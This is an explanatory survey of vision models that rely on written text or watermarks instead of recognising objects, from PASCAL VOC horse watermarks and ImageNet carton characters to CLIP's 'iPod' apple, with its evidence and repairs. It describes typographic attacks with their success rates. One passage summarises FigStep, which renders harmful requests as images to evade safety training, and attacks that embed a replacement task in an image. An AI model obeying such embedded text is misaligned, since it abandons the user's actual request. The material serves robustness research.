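# Models that read the written label instead of recognizing the object

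## What it means to read a label instead of recognizing an object

Software that recognizes what is in a picture can use both the look of the objects and any legible words, such as a watermark, a shop sign, or a note stuck to a jar. The words and the objects usually agree, so the answers alone do not show whether the software used the words or the look of the objects.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong in a classifier trained to separate chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from other chest X-rays. The researchers built the classifier on PubMedCLIP, a published model that turns medical images into lists of numbers. On scans held back for testing, its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6%, but its results differed between two collections of scans. It classified every test scan correctly in the collection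 from the US National Institutes of Health, which contained no COVID-19 cases. In the other collection, which came from many different sources, it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-free test scans (40%). The researchers then traced what made PubMedCLIP treat pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar. In the pairs they present, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images.

A model takes a text shortcut when it relies on readable text that usually accompanies an object instead of on the object's appearance. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the broader term "shortcut" for any decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' posture. *Unmasking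 Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the term to image classifiers that give the right answer for an irrelevant reason.

High test accuracy cannot rule out a text shortcut, because developers normally split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Whatever appears with an object in the training pictures then also appears with it in the test pictures. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position instead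 of shape, and nothing in the training pictures indicated which one the researchers intended.

The same argument applies to a printed word as to position. If a company's name appears in most photographs of garbage trucks, the rules "find the name" and "find the truck" will score nearly the same, and adding more photographs with the same pattern won't change that. Only pictures that show the name without a truck, or a truck without the name, can separate the two rules. Kauffmann and colleagues noticed the weakness in their X-ray classifier only because they knew which collection each scan came from and checked the two collections separately.

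### How a contrastive model matches pictures to words

PubMedCLIP is adapted from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Much of the research on text shortcuts is about CLIP. According to the paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It has an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length.

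At each training step the computer takes a batch of N images with their N captions and compares every image with every caption. Of the N² combinations, N are true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs become more similar and the N² − N mismatched ones less so. A model that learns in this way is a contrastive model. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

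cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The CLIP score is this number computed for an image vector and a text vector from CLIP.

After training, the same comparison can sort pictures into categories the developers never trained it on. The user writes out the candidate names ("a photo of an apple", "a photo of an iPod"), and the program picks the one whose vector lies closest to the image's. This is zero-shot classification. To turn the scores c₁, c₂, … into percentages, the program applies a softmax:

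pₖ = exp(s · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cⱼ)

Here s is a scale factor that CLIP learned during training, with a maximum of 100. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the released model's outputs as cosine similarities times 100.

In an example with invented numbers, a plain apple scores 0.27 for "apple" and 0.20 for "iPod". After someone attaches a note with "iPod" written on it, the score for "apple" falls to 0.24 and the score for "iPod" rises to 0.27.

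| Picture (invented scores) | CLIP score, "apple" | CLIP score, "iPod" | Share for "apple" | Share for "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 0.27 | 0.20 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Apple with note | 0.24 | 0.27 | about 5% | about 95% |

With two candidates, only the gap between the scores matters. In the first row the gap is 0.07, which the scale factor raises to 7, and exp(7) is about 1,097, so the odds are about 1,097 to 1 for "apple". In the second row the gap is 0.03 in favor of "iPod", and exp(3) is about 20, so the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%. Without the scale factor, the same gap would give "iPod" 50.7%. The apple's score dropped by only 0.03, so the 95% does not mean that the image vector has lost nearly all trace of the apple. Gaps of this size are ordinary in practice. OpenAI's code page has a demonstration where CLIP gives "a diagram" 99.3% and "a dog" 0.4%, which implies a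 gap of about 0.055 between their scores.

CLIP is trained only to match images with captions. Nothing in this task singles out objects, and a word that appears in both the image and the caption is excellent evidence for a match. Kauffmann and colleagues offer this as the reason CLIP gives text so much weight. They compared it with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models that learn from images without captions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score depended on a logo in the corner, while the other two models' scores depended on the truck. This fits the explanation, but the models also learned from different images, so captions may not account for the whole difference.

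### From image encoder to vision-language model

CLIP can only rank texts it is given, while a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, answers in text. Alibaba's Qwen series has a typical design. An image encoder produces a vector for each patch of the picture, a small network called a merger reshapes those vectors, and the language model receives them in the same sequence as the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them in the Qwen 2.5 version as entering "like the embedding of any other token". A token is a word or a fragment of one. The image encoder in that version began with CLIP-style training. A system in which a vision-language model chooses actions, on a screen or through a robot, is called a vision-language agent.

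CLIP learned to read text in images as a side effect of matching images to captions, but developers of vision-language models train for this ability deliberately. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 million real-world samples for training the model to transcribe text in images, plus about 30 million synthetic samples that add 29 more languages. Customers want these models to handle receipts, charts and screenshots, so developers cannot simply remove the ability.

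### Where the text sits

The text can be a mark that accompanies one class in a dataset but was not added to deceive, like the annotations on the COVID-19 scans. The model learns the association from that one dataset and makes errors when it sees the object without the mark, or the mark without the object.

A typographic attack places a misleading word, called the attack word, in a picture or scene so that a model names the word instead of the object. OpenAI introduced the term in 2021, the year of its experiment with an apple labelled "iPod", and pointed out that such an attack needs only pen and paper. The note on the apple affects CLIP because CLIP can read in general, so its training data did not need to include apples with notes attached. Handwritten notes and watermarks are both embedded text, meaning words that appear in the pixels of the image.

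Text can also reach a vision-language model through the question rather than the image. If someone asks whether it is safe to leave bleach within a toddler's reach, the question already describes the danger, and a model can answer correctly without a photograph. In a safety test, this flaw is known as visual leakage. Unlike a typographic attack, it may lead to a correct answer, but the test then counts that answer as evidence of visual understanding when the model may not have used the image.

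Text in an image can also be a command, which needs separate treatment from a misleading label. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), a paper on defending models against typographic attacks, groups misleading labels with two studies of written instructions as one family of attack. One study, FigStep, rendered harmful requests as pictures of text to get around safety training that covers typed requests. The other embedded a new task in the image to replace the one the user had set. This grouping is defensible because every one of these attacks requires the model to read the words. But a label such as "iPod" misidentifies an object, whereas "ignore the question and describe something else" exploits the model's training to follow instructions. A model could recognize every object in the picture and still obey, so better recognition would not prevent this failure, and the failure is poor evidence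 that a model cannot tell an apple from an iPod.

### Two kinds of evidence

An intervention test adds, removes or changes the text, keeps the rest of the image fixed, and checks whether the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give this an exact form. Take the images that do not carry a certain tag and that the model does not assign to class j. Their "spurious score" is the share of those images that the model moves into class j once the tag is added:

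score = P(answer is j with the tag | answer was not j without it)

They counted a model as reliant on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and artifact they tried.

Kauffmann and colleagues ran a simpler test on truck pictures from eight classes, adding a logo to every picture so that its presence no longer helped tell the classes apart. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while a classifier built on SimCLR lost 0.3 points and one built on BarlowTwins lost none. After the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text, the CLIP classifier's accuracy was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. The classifier had therefore used text as a shortcut, but only in part, since it kept most of its accuracy when the logos were added.

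A written note also covers part of the scene and adds a bright rectangle, and either change might confuse a model that cannot read. Lu and colleagues checked for this with 600 attacked pictures and two vision-language models. Average accuracy was 88.9% on the clean pictures and 57.1% with the attack words in place. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise restyling the words raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changes that altered or removed their meaning raised it to 86.6%. This second group includes deleting the text outright, so its average doesn't isolate the effect of meaning. But it also includes nonsense characters and vaguer words ("object" for "pen"), which leave something written in the same place, so most of the drop in accuracy evidently came from what the words meant.

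The other kind of evidence is an attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each pixel is said to have contributed to a model's output. In the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used, layer-wise relevance propagation, the computer works backwards through the model and divides the output f(x) among the d input values, so that the scores R₁, …, R_d add up to it:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

A hot spot on a watermark suggests that the watermark influenced the model's output. Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of this method to find the annotations on the X-rays without having to suspect text beforehand. This is a major advantage of attribution maps over intervention tests, which require someone to think of what to change.

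Adebayo and colleagues are much less confident in attribution maps. They trained some models to depend on a planted artifact, such as a hospital tag on hand X-rays, and others not to, so they knew which models used it. Four attribution methods could pick out a visible tag when the researchers already knew to look for it, but the maps could also highlight the tag in models that did not use it. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told about the artifacts could not identify the faulty models with any of the explanation methods they were given.

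The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Layer-wise relevance propagation was not among the four methods, and in the measurements for an unknown artifact, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of images that did not contain the artifact, so the maps could not have highlighted it. Kauffmann and colleagues examined scans that did contain the annotations. Still, the false alarms are a good reason to treat a heatmap as grounds for suspicion and to confirm a text shortcut with an intervention.

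### When reading is the right thing to do

A model should often read the text in an image. Shampoo and conditioner come in matching bottles, so the printed word is the best evidence of which is which, and road signs are meant to be read. Relying on the text is a fault when the question is about the object and the model answers from the words instead of from what it could see of the object itself.

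Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Read or Ignore?* with a street scene and two questions: may the car proceed, and what is the speed limit? A model misled by a stray word stops the car but correctly gives the limit as 20 km/h. A model with a defence that suppresses reading lets the car proceed but wrongly gives the limit as 60 km/h. They built a benchmark with four versions of each scene, combining a question about either an object or text with a picture that is either clean or contains misleading words. On the object questions, models without a defence relied too much on the misleading words. Defences that suppressed text in general reduced this problem but made the models worse at reading.

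The choice is hard to build into a model because attack words lower accuracy by looking like answers. In a further experiment with 1,810 picture-and-question pairs, Lu and colleagues replaced the attack words with others that varied in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they fitted the picture. Irrelevant words left accuracy close to its level on clean pictures, and whether they fitted the picture made little difference. Relevant words that contradicted the picture lowered the two models' accuracy by 10 to 12 points more than relevant words that fitted it.

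## Watermarks that gave away the class: PASCAL VOC horses and ImageNet cartons

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The task is to decide which of 20 kinds of object, such as cars, boats and horses, each one contains. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright line at the bottom or bottom left. The line was distinctive of horse pictures, so it was evidence that a picture showed a horse. Computer vision researchers used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing this, according to Lapuschkin and colleagues, who describe how a comparison of two classifiers revealed it.

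One of the two classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older method that is not a neural network. It describes the edge patterns in many small patches of the picture and summarizes them separately for eight areas (the whole picture, three sections of it, and its four quarters). It then applies a linear rule to the combined list of numbers. The other classifier was a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then adjusted it on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, so the two classifiers had different training data.

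The Fisher vector classifier and the network scored almost the same on horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. Over all 20 classes, the network led by 12 points. The horse scores did not reveal that one of the two classifiers was using the copyright line.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap

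Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Suppose that neuron j has received a relevance of Rⱼ, and that neuron i in the layer below contributed an amount zᵢⱼ to neuron j's activity. Neuron i then gets a share of Rⱼ in proportion to its contribution, and its own relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons above it:

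Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

If neuron j has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.3. The shares always add up to the neuron's relevance, so the total is the same in every layer. This conservation property makes the pixel scores add up to the model's output, but it doesn't guarantee that relevance is assigned to the right pixels. Splitting each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs would also conserve the total, whatever the model had learned. Lapuschkin and colleagues used an equal split for the last step of the Fisher vector classifier, from patches to pixels, which is why its heatmaps look coarse. For the other steps, the proportional rule has several variants, including LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable, and LRP-αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

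For a picture of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap was hottest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was hottest on the copyright line in the lower left corner.

### Sorting the heatmaps into strategies

A person can study a few heatmaps this way but not thousands, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and shape. It then applies spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a network and finds groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. A large gap between consecutive eigenvalues indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at the few resulting groups and decides what the heatmaps in each have in common.

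For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", there were four groups:

- a horse, often with its rider
- the copyright line in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- the copyright line in wide pictures

The copyright line probably forms two groups because squeezing upright and wide pictures into the same shape puts it in different places. The line alone could not have produced an average precision of 80%, since four fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. The hurdles also matter, because many of those pictures came from show jumping.

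SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network had behaved well on horses, and its heatmaps had looked sound when the researchers inspected them by hand. It needs square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output.

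### Cutting the tag out and pasting it on a car

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the copyright line out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's answer stayed virtually the same. They also edited an image to place a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse in that image, but it reported one after they added the copyright line.

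The meadow was in both versions of the picture, but the model classified only the version with the line as a horse. The meadow may still have helped, since horses often stand on grass. These intervention tests on example images show that the line could decide the answer, but not how often it did so across the benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only one classifier relied on the watermark. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate numbers for each area of the picture, so a linear rule can easily pick up a mark that is always in the same corner. PASCAL VOC is also small and not very varied, whereas the network had already learned from ImageNet, whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it mostly had to regroup what it could already recognize. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because the classifiers differed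 in both design and training data.

### Heatmaps that highlight a watermark whether or not the model uses it

The horse case became a standard example of what heatmaps can reveal. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether it deserves that status. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent logo with some text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version and tested every network on all three.

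The performance measure, AUROC, is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. A perfect classifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A program that used only the watermark would get 0.80 on the version where most dogs are marked, because in 64% of dog–cat pairs only the dog has the mark, and in another 32% the two tie, which counts as half.

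| Watermark in training | Tested with mark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with mark on half of each | Tested with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on mostly marked dogs did best when the test pictures followed the same pattern. When the mark stopped being informative, their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which is clear evidence that they used it as a shortcut. The fall was smaller on pictures with no marks at all. This makes sense because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Removing the mark from every picture takes the same cue from cats and dogs, but when half of each have it, marked cats move ahead of unmarked dogs. Even without marks, these networks stayed below the 0.90 of networks that had never seen marks in training, so they had probably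 learned somewhat less about the animals themselves.

Clark and colleagues next computed heatmaps with five methods, including LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For each picture, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. This ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 for the same pictures without it. The pattern held for all three groups of networks, so a high ratio did not show that a network used the watermark as a cue. The heatmaps assigned the watermark the highest importance for the networks that had never seen one in training.

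Whether a test picture contained the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark accounted for at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps.

For networks trained with the mark on half of each class, a heatmap that highlights the mark may be correct, because a good classifier might have to process the mark in order to cancel it out and recognize the animal underneath. Such a heatmap would still not be evidence of a shortcut. This defence doesn't cover the networks trained without any marks, which could not have learned to cancel them.

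Clark and colleagues also reversed the number code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. Before the reversal, LRP-ε gave the bright watermark more importance than the same area without it, but afterward it gave the watermark less. LRP-αβ still gave it more. A method for finding out what a model relies on should not depend on an arbitrary choice of number code.

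Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, Clark and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation itself, and their results weaken part of the 2019 evidence. If a heatmap highlights a conspicuous mark in almost any model, we should expect a hot spot on the copyright line even from a classifier that doesn't use it. We should also expect the two SpRAy groups with the copyright line, because SpRAy sorts heatmaps and any faults in them affect its groups.

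The cut-and-paste tests don't have this problem because they compare the classifier's answers and don't use the heatmap. If the classifier didn't use the copyright line, adding that line to a picture of a car would not make the classifier predict a horse.

Some of the 2019 heatmap evidence also counts against the criticism. The neural network's heatmap for the same horse picture was not hottest on the copyright line, which is hard to explain if heatmaps only pick out conspicuous marks. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants of the method for the two classifiers, so this was not a controlled comparison. Clark and colleagues tested only one kind of small network, with default settings, and did not test a Fisher vector classifier. The safest conclusion is that the heatmap correctly suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright line, and the edited pictures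 confirmed it.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, training on ImageNet helped the neural network ignore the copyright line. But ImageNet has its own watermark problem. Its standard version contains more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and developers often train a network on it before adapting the network to another task. In the "carton" (cardboard box) class, many training pictures have Chinese characters across the middle naming a carton factory or a person to contact there. These pictures evidently come from sellers' advertisements.

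Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to datasets of this size in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Their program scores each class by how cleanly its heatmaps fall into separate groups, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes. A check on handwritten digits suggests that the score contains some information about the model. For each digit from 0 to 9, they trained a network on data in which a fifth of the examples of that digit had a special color. The heatmaps separated clearly for six digits. For five of these, the network's accuracy fell below 30% when every test digit had the color, so it had learned the color as a cue.

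Heatmap separation did not always match how much the color confused the network. The heatmaps for the digit 1 separated although the color caused comparatively little confusion, while those for the digit 8 did not separate although the network often mistook colored digits for an 8. Each digit had its own color, and some colors may have been more conspicuous than others. On ImageNet, a high score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious feature, but a low score did not rule one out.

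*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier work using SpRAy found that VGG16, a widely used ImageNet network, predicted "carton" from watermark characters.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) describe the carton watermark as their own discovery, although Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, credit Anders and colleagues as well. Li and colleagues certainly added a large intervention test. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50, a common neural network, got only 48% of them right, against 76% over all classes. The standard test therefore contained a clue, unlike in PASCAL VOC, where the test pictures had the copyright line too. But a low score on one class in a thousand is easy to overlook,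 and researchers can't tell its cause from the score alone.

For their test, called ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in translucent white across every validation picture. A model that uses the watermark as a sign of a carton should then do better on cartons, where the false cue happens to point to the right answer, and worse on other classes. Every model in their main comparison did. On average, accuracy over all classes fell by 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points. A selection shows how widely the effect varied:

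| Model | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change over all classes (points) | Change on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE (ViT-H/14) | ImageNet, largely without labels | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG (ViT-H/14) | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
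| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI's captioned web images | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 2 billion captioned web images | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

Larger models and larger datasets reduced the effect but did not remove it. CLIP's result is the most surprising, because it classified the images zero-shot, with no training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues point out that many carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, also have such watermarks. The association therefore seems to come from the web rather than from how ImageNet's makers chose their pictures.

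The evidence about CLIP is weaker than it looks in the table. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a rise of 12 points is only six more cartons recognized. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on a newer set with ten cartons, OpenAI's CLIP recognized no additional cartons, although the probability it gave to "carton" still went up. The evidence about ResNet-50 is much stronger, because it recognized 20 more of the 50 cartons.

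### Characters as a pattern

The other watermarks that Li and colleagues tried on ResNet-50 suggest that the model was responding to the look of the characters rather than reading them. The Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with boxes, raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Korean text raised it by 34 points, the Chinese characters for the numbers one to six by 22, and Japanese text by 18. The English word "shortcut" raised it by only 8 points, and Arabic text by 4. Dense, complex characters worked best whatever they meant, even when they were Korean rather than Chinese. ResNet-50 had no training in language that would let it read a factory's name, but it had learned that a band of such characters usually appears with a carton.

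Unlike the "iPod" note, the carton watermark is therefore a text shortcut that works even if the model cannot read the text. Anyone who wanted to trigger it would have to know that the watermark appeared in training pictures of cartons.

With the Chinese watermark, ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points over all classes. Covering part of the object may account for some of this loss, but probably not most of it, because the network lost only 6.4 points with the English word and between 2.7 and 12.3 with the other alternatives.

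The average probability the network assigned to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, far less than accuracy fell, so it must have assigned some of the newly misclassified pictures to other classes.

### Watermark detectors in other classes

Bykov and colleagues looked for those other classes. They made copies of 998 ImageNet pictures and added a random seven-character string to each copy in a random place. The strings were in Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. For 20 well-known networks trained on ImageNet, they then measured how well each of the 1,000 class scores distinguished the marked copies from the originals. They again used AUROC, which here is the probability that a class score is higher for a marked picture than for a clean one.

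Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits most increased the scores of classes like "web site" and "book jacket", which do tend to contain text. Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and they raised the scores of classes less obviously related to text, such as "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The scores of some other classes consistently fell when Chinese characters were present. In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them.

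AUROC measures whether a score rises consistently, not whether it rises enough to change the model's answer. The "broom" score could rise slightly on nearly every watermarked picture and never be the highest. The watermark therefore has some influence on the 285 classes, but only a test like ImageNet-W can determine how much it reduces accuracy. The two studies are consistent, since influence on many classes would explain why ResNet-50 misclassified so many watermarked pictures as something other than cartons.

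This sensitivity also matters for tasks that don't involve cartons, because developers often keep the inner layers of an ImageNet network and train only a new last layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 other categories. Before training the new layer, they ranked the network's internal features by how well each one detected Chinese characters, and left out the most sensitive. Leaving out 0.5% of the features clearly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the watermark, and they could leave out up to 10% with no significant loss of accuracy. This repair takes little effort once someone has identified the shortcut.

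Anders and colleagues proposed two other repairs. One is to add the artifact to pictures of all classes and continue training, so that it stops being informative. The other needs little or no further training. It estimates a direction v (a vector of length 1) that represents the artifact inside the network, and moves every picture's internal vector x to the same position along that direction:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

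Here I is the identity matrix and z is the average internal vector of pictures without the artifact. The first term removes x's component along v, and the second replaces it with the average component from clean pictures. The repair assumes that the network represents everything else in directions at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the direction for the watermark overlaps with the one for, say, printed cardboard, the repair damages both.

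### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues named their paper after the fairground game Whac-A-Mole because reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 with several methods, each meant to reduce a particular shortcut. One repaints the training pictures in different artistic styles so that the network can't rely on surface texture, and another swaps the backgrounds. Both somewhat reduced the shortcut they targeted, but the gain on cartons from the false watermark rose from 30 to 36 points, probably because the watermark remains visible, or even stands out more, after the repainting. Adding random watermarks to the training pictures reduced the gain to 14 points, while reliance on the background rose very slightly.

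The difference between 30 and 36 points is only three cartons, so ImageNet is weak evidence for the effect. Better evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each training picture also has a background and a second object, for instance an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. Each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both cues match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the training pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%.

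A network with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mixture as its training data. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the accompanying object was, and 69.2 when both were. Testing one cue at a time would have made the network look fairly robust.

Li and colleagues then used a method that gives extra weight to the groups of pictures on which a network does worst. It needs labels showing which pictures have the misleading cue to form the groups. When they labelled only the backgrounds, the loss from a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the loss from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. Labelling only the objects had the opposite result. With another method, which discards training pictures until the groups are equal in size, the loss from a misleading background rose from 15.4 points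 to 60.2. These are averages over six runs, and the changes are far too large to be noise.

When the background no longer predicts the answer, the network still has another easy cue that is right 95% of the time, and the shape of the car remains harder to learn. With labels for both cues, the extra-weight method cut the accuracy loss on pictures where both misled from 69.2 points to 16.4, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about six points.

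Li and colleagues' own remedy does not need such labels, but someone still has to name the shortcuts in advance. It trains several last layers, each on pictures altered to disrupt one shortcut, and another component weights the layers for each new picture. This reduced the drop in accuracy on UrbanCars when both cues mislead to 5.9 points, and reduced the accuracy gain from the watermark on ImageNet cartons from 30 points to 10.

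In PASCAL VOC, someone had to know that copyright lines have nothing to do with horses, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that this need for prior knowledge is normal. Developers can now use generative models to edit a suspected shortcut out of their pictures, for example by removing a watermark, but real datasets contain several shortcuts and any set of edits covers only some of them. A better training method cannot, in general, make up for the missing knowledge. As the paper notes, citing a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues, two different causal structures can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable.

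## The apple labelled "iPod": CLIP in 2021

Unlike ResNet-50, CLIP could read English. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits co-author Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested attacking it with written words, and co-author Chelsea Voss ran the tests. CLIP probably learned to read from web images whose captions repeat the words printed in them. The experiments in this section date from 2021 and 2022 and concern the first CLIP models, not current ones.

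Goh and colleagues found no case where CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, although it could distinguish Chinese writing from Arabic. So when the Chinese watermark in the carton test made CLIP more likely to answer "carton", the model was probably responding to how the characters looked, as ResNet-50 did.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Each neuron in an image encoder outputs a number for every picture, and researchers say the neuron responds to whatever makes this number high. Goh and colleagues searched a dataset for the pictures each neuron responded to most. They also adjusted the pixels of an image until a neuron's output was as high as they could make it.

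One neuron responded to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such a neuron multimodal because it responds to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. They compare it to a neuron that neuroscientists reported in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Inception v1, an older network trained without captions, had a neuron that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

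Another neuron in CLIP, which OpenAI called the finance neuron, responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". A simple classifier built on CLIP shows how this could cause an error. It computes the score of class k as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs:

score(k) = w₁ₖx₁ + w₂ₖx₂ + … + wₙₖxₙ

Here xᵢ is the output of neuron i, and wᵢₖ is the weight of that neuron for class k. A piggy bank raises the output of the finance neuron, which raises the score for "piggy bank". Dollar signs raise the same output, so they also raise that score. If the dollar signs are on a picture of a poodle, the score for "piggy bank" can exceed the score for the dog.

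The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how dollar signs made CLIP classify a poodle as a piggy bank. According to Vice's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper*, dollar signs also made it classify a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings as piggy banks.

A single neuron can have this much influence because a few neurons carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier that used only three neurons per class on average. It ranked the right class among the top five of 1,000 classes for 56.4% of ImageNet pictures.

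### Handwritten notes and a test on 1,000 pictures

For the first attacks, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. Goh and colleagues claim only that such labels often changed CLIP's answer, although Vice reported that CLIP never recognized the labelled apple.

The researchers automated the attack to measure how often it worked. A program printed the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures. An attack counted as successful if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. Without the added text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the pictures.

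| Target class | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The dollar signs worked on just over a third of the pictures, so the poodle and the chainsaw were favorable examples. The most successful attack in the paper worked 97% of the time. The researchers had looked for words that would work, either by studying what the neurons responded to or by trying short class names, so an average word would probably do worse.

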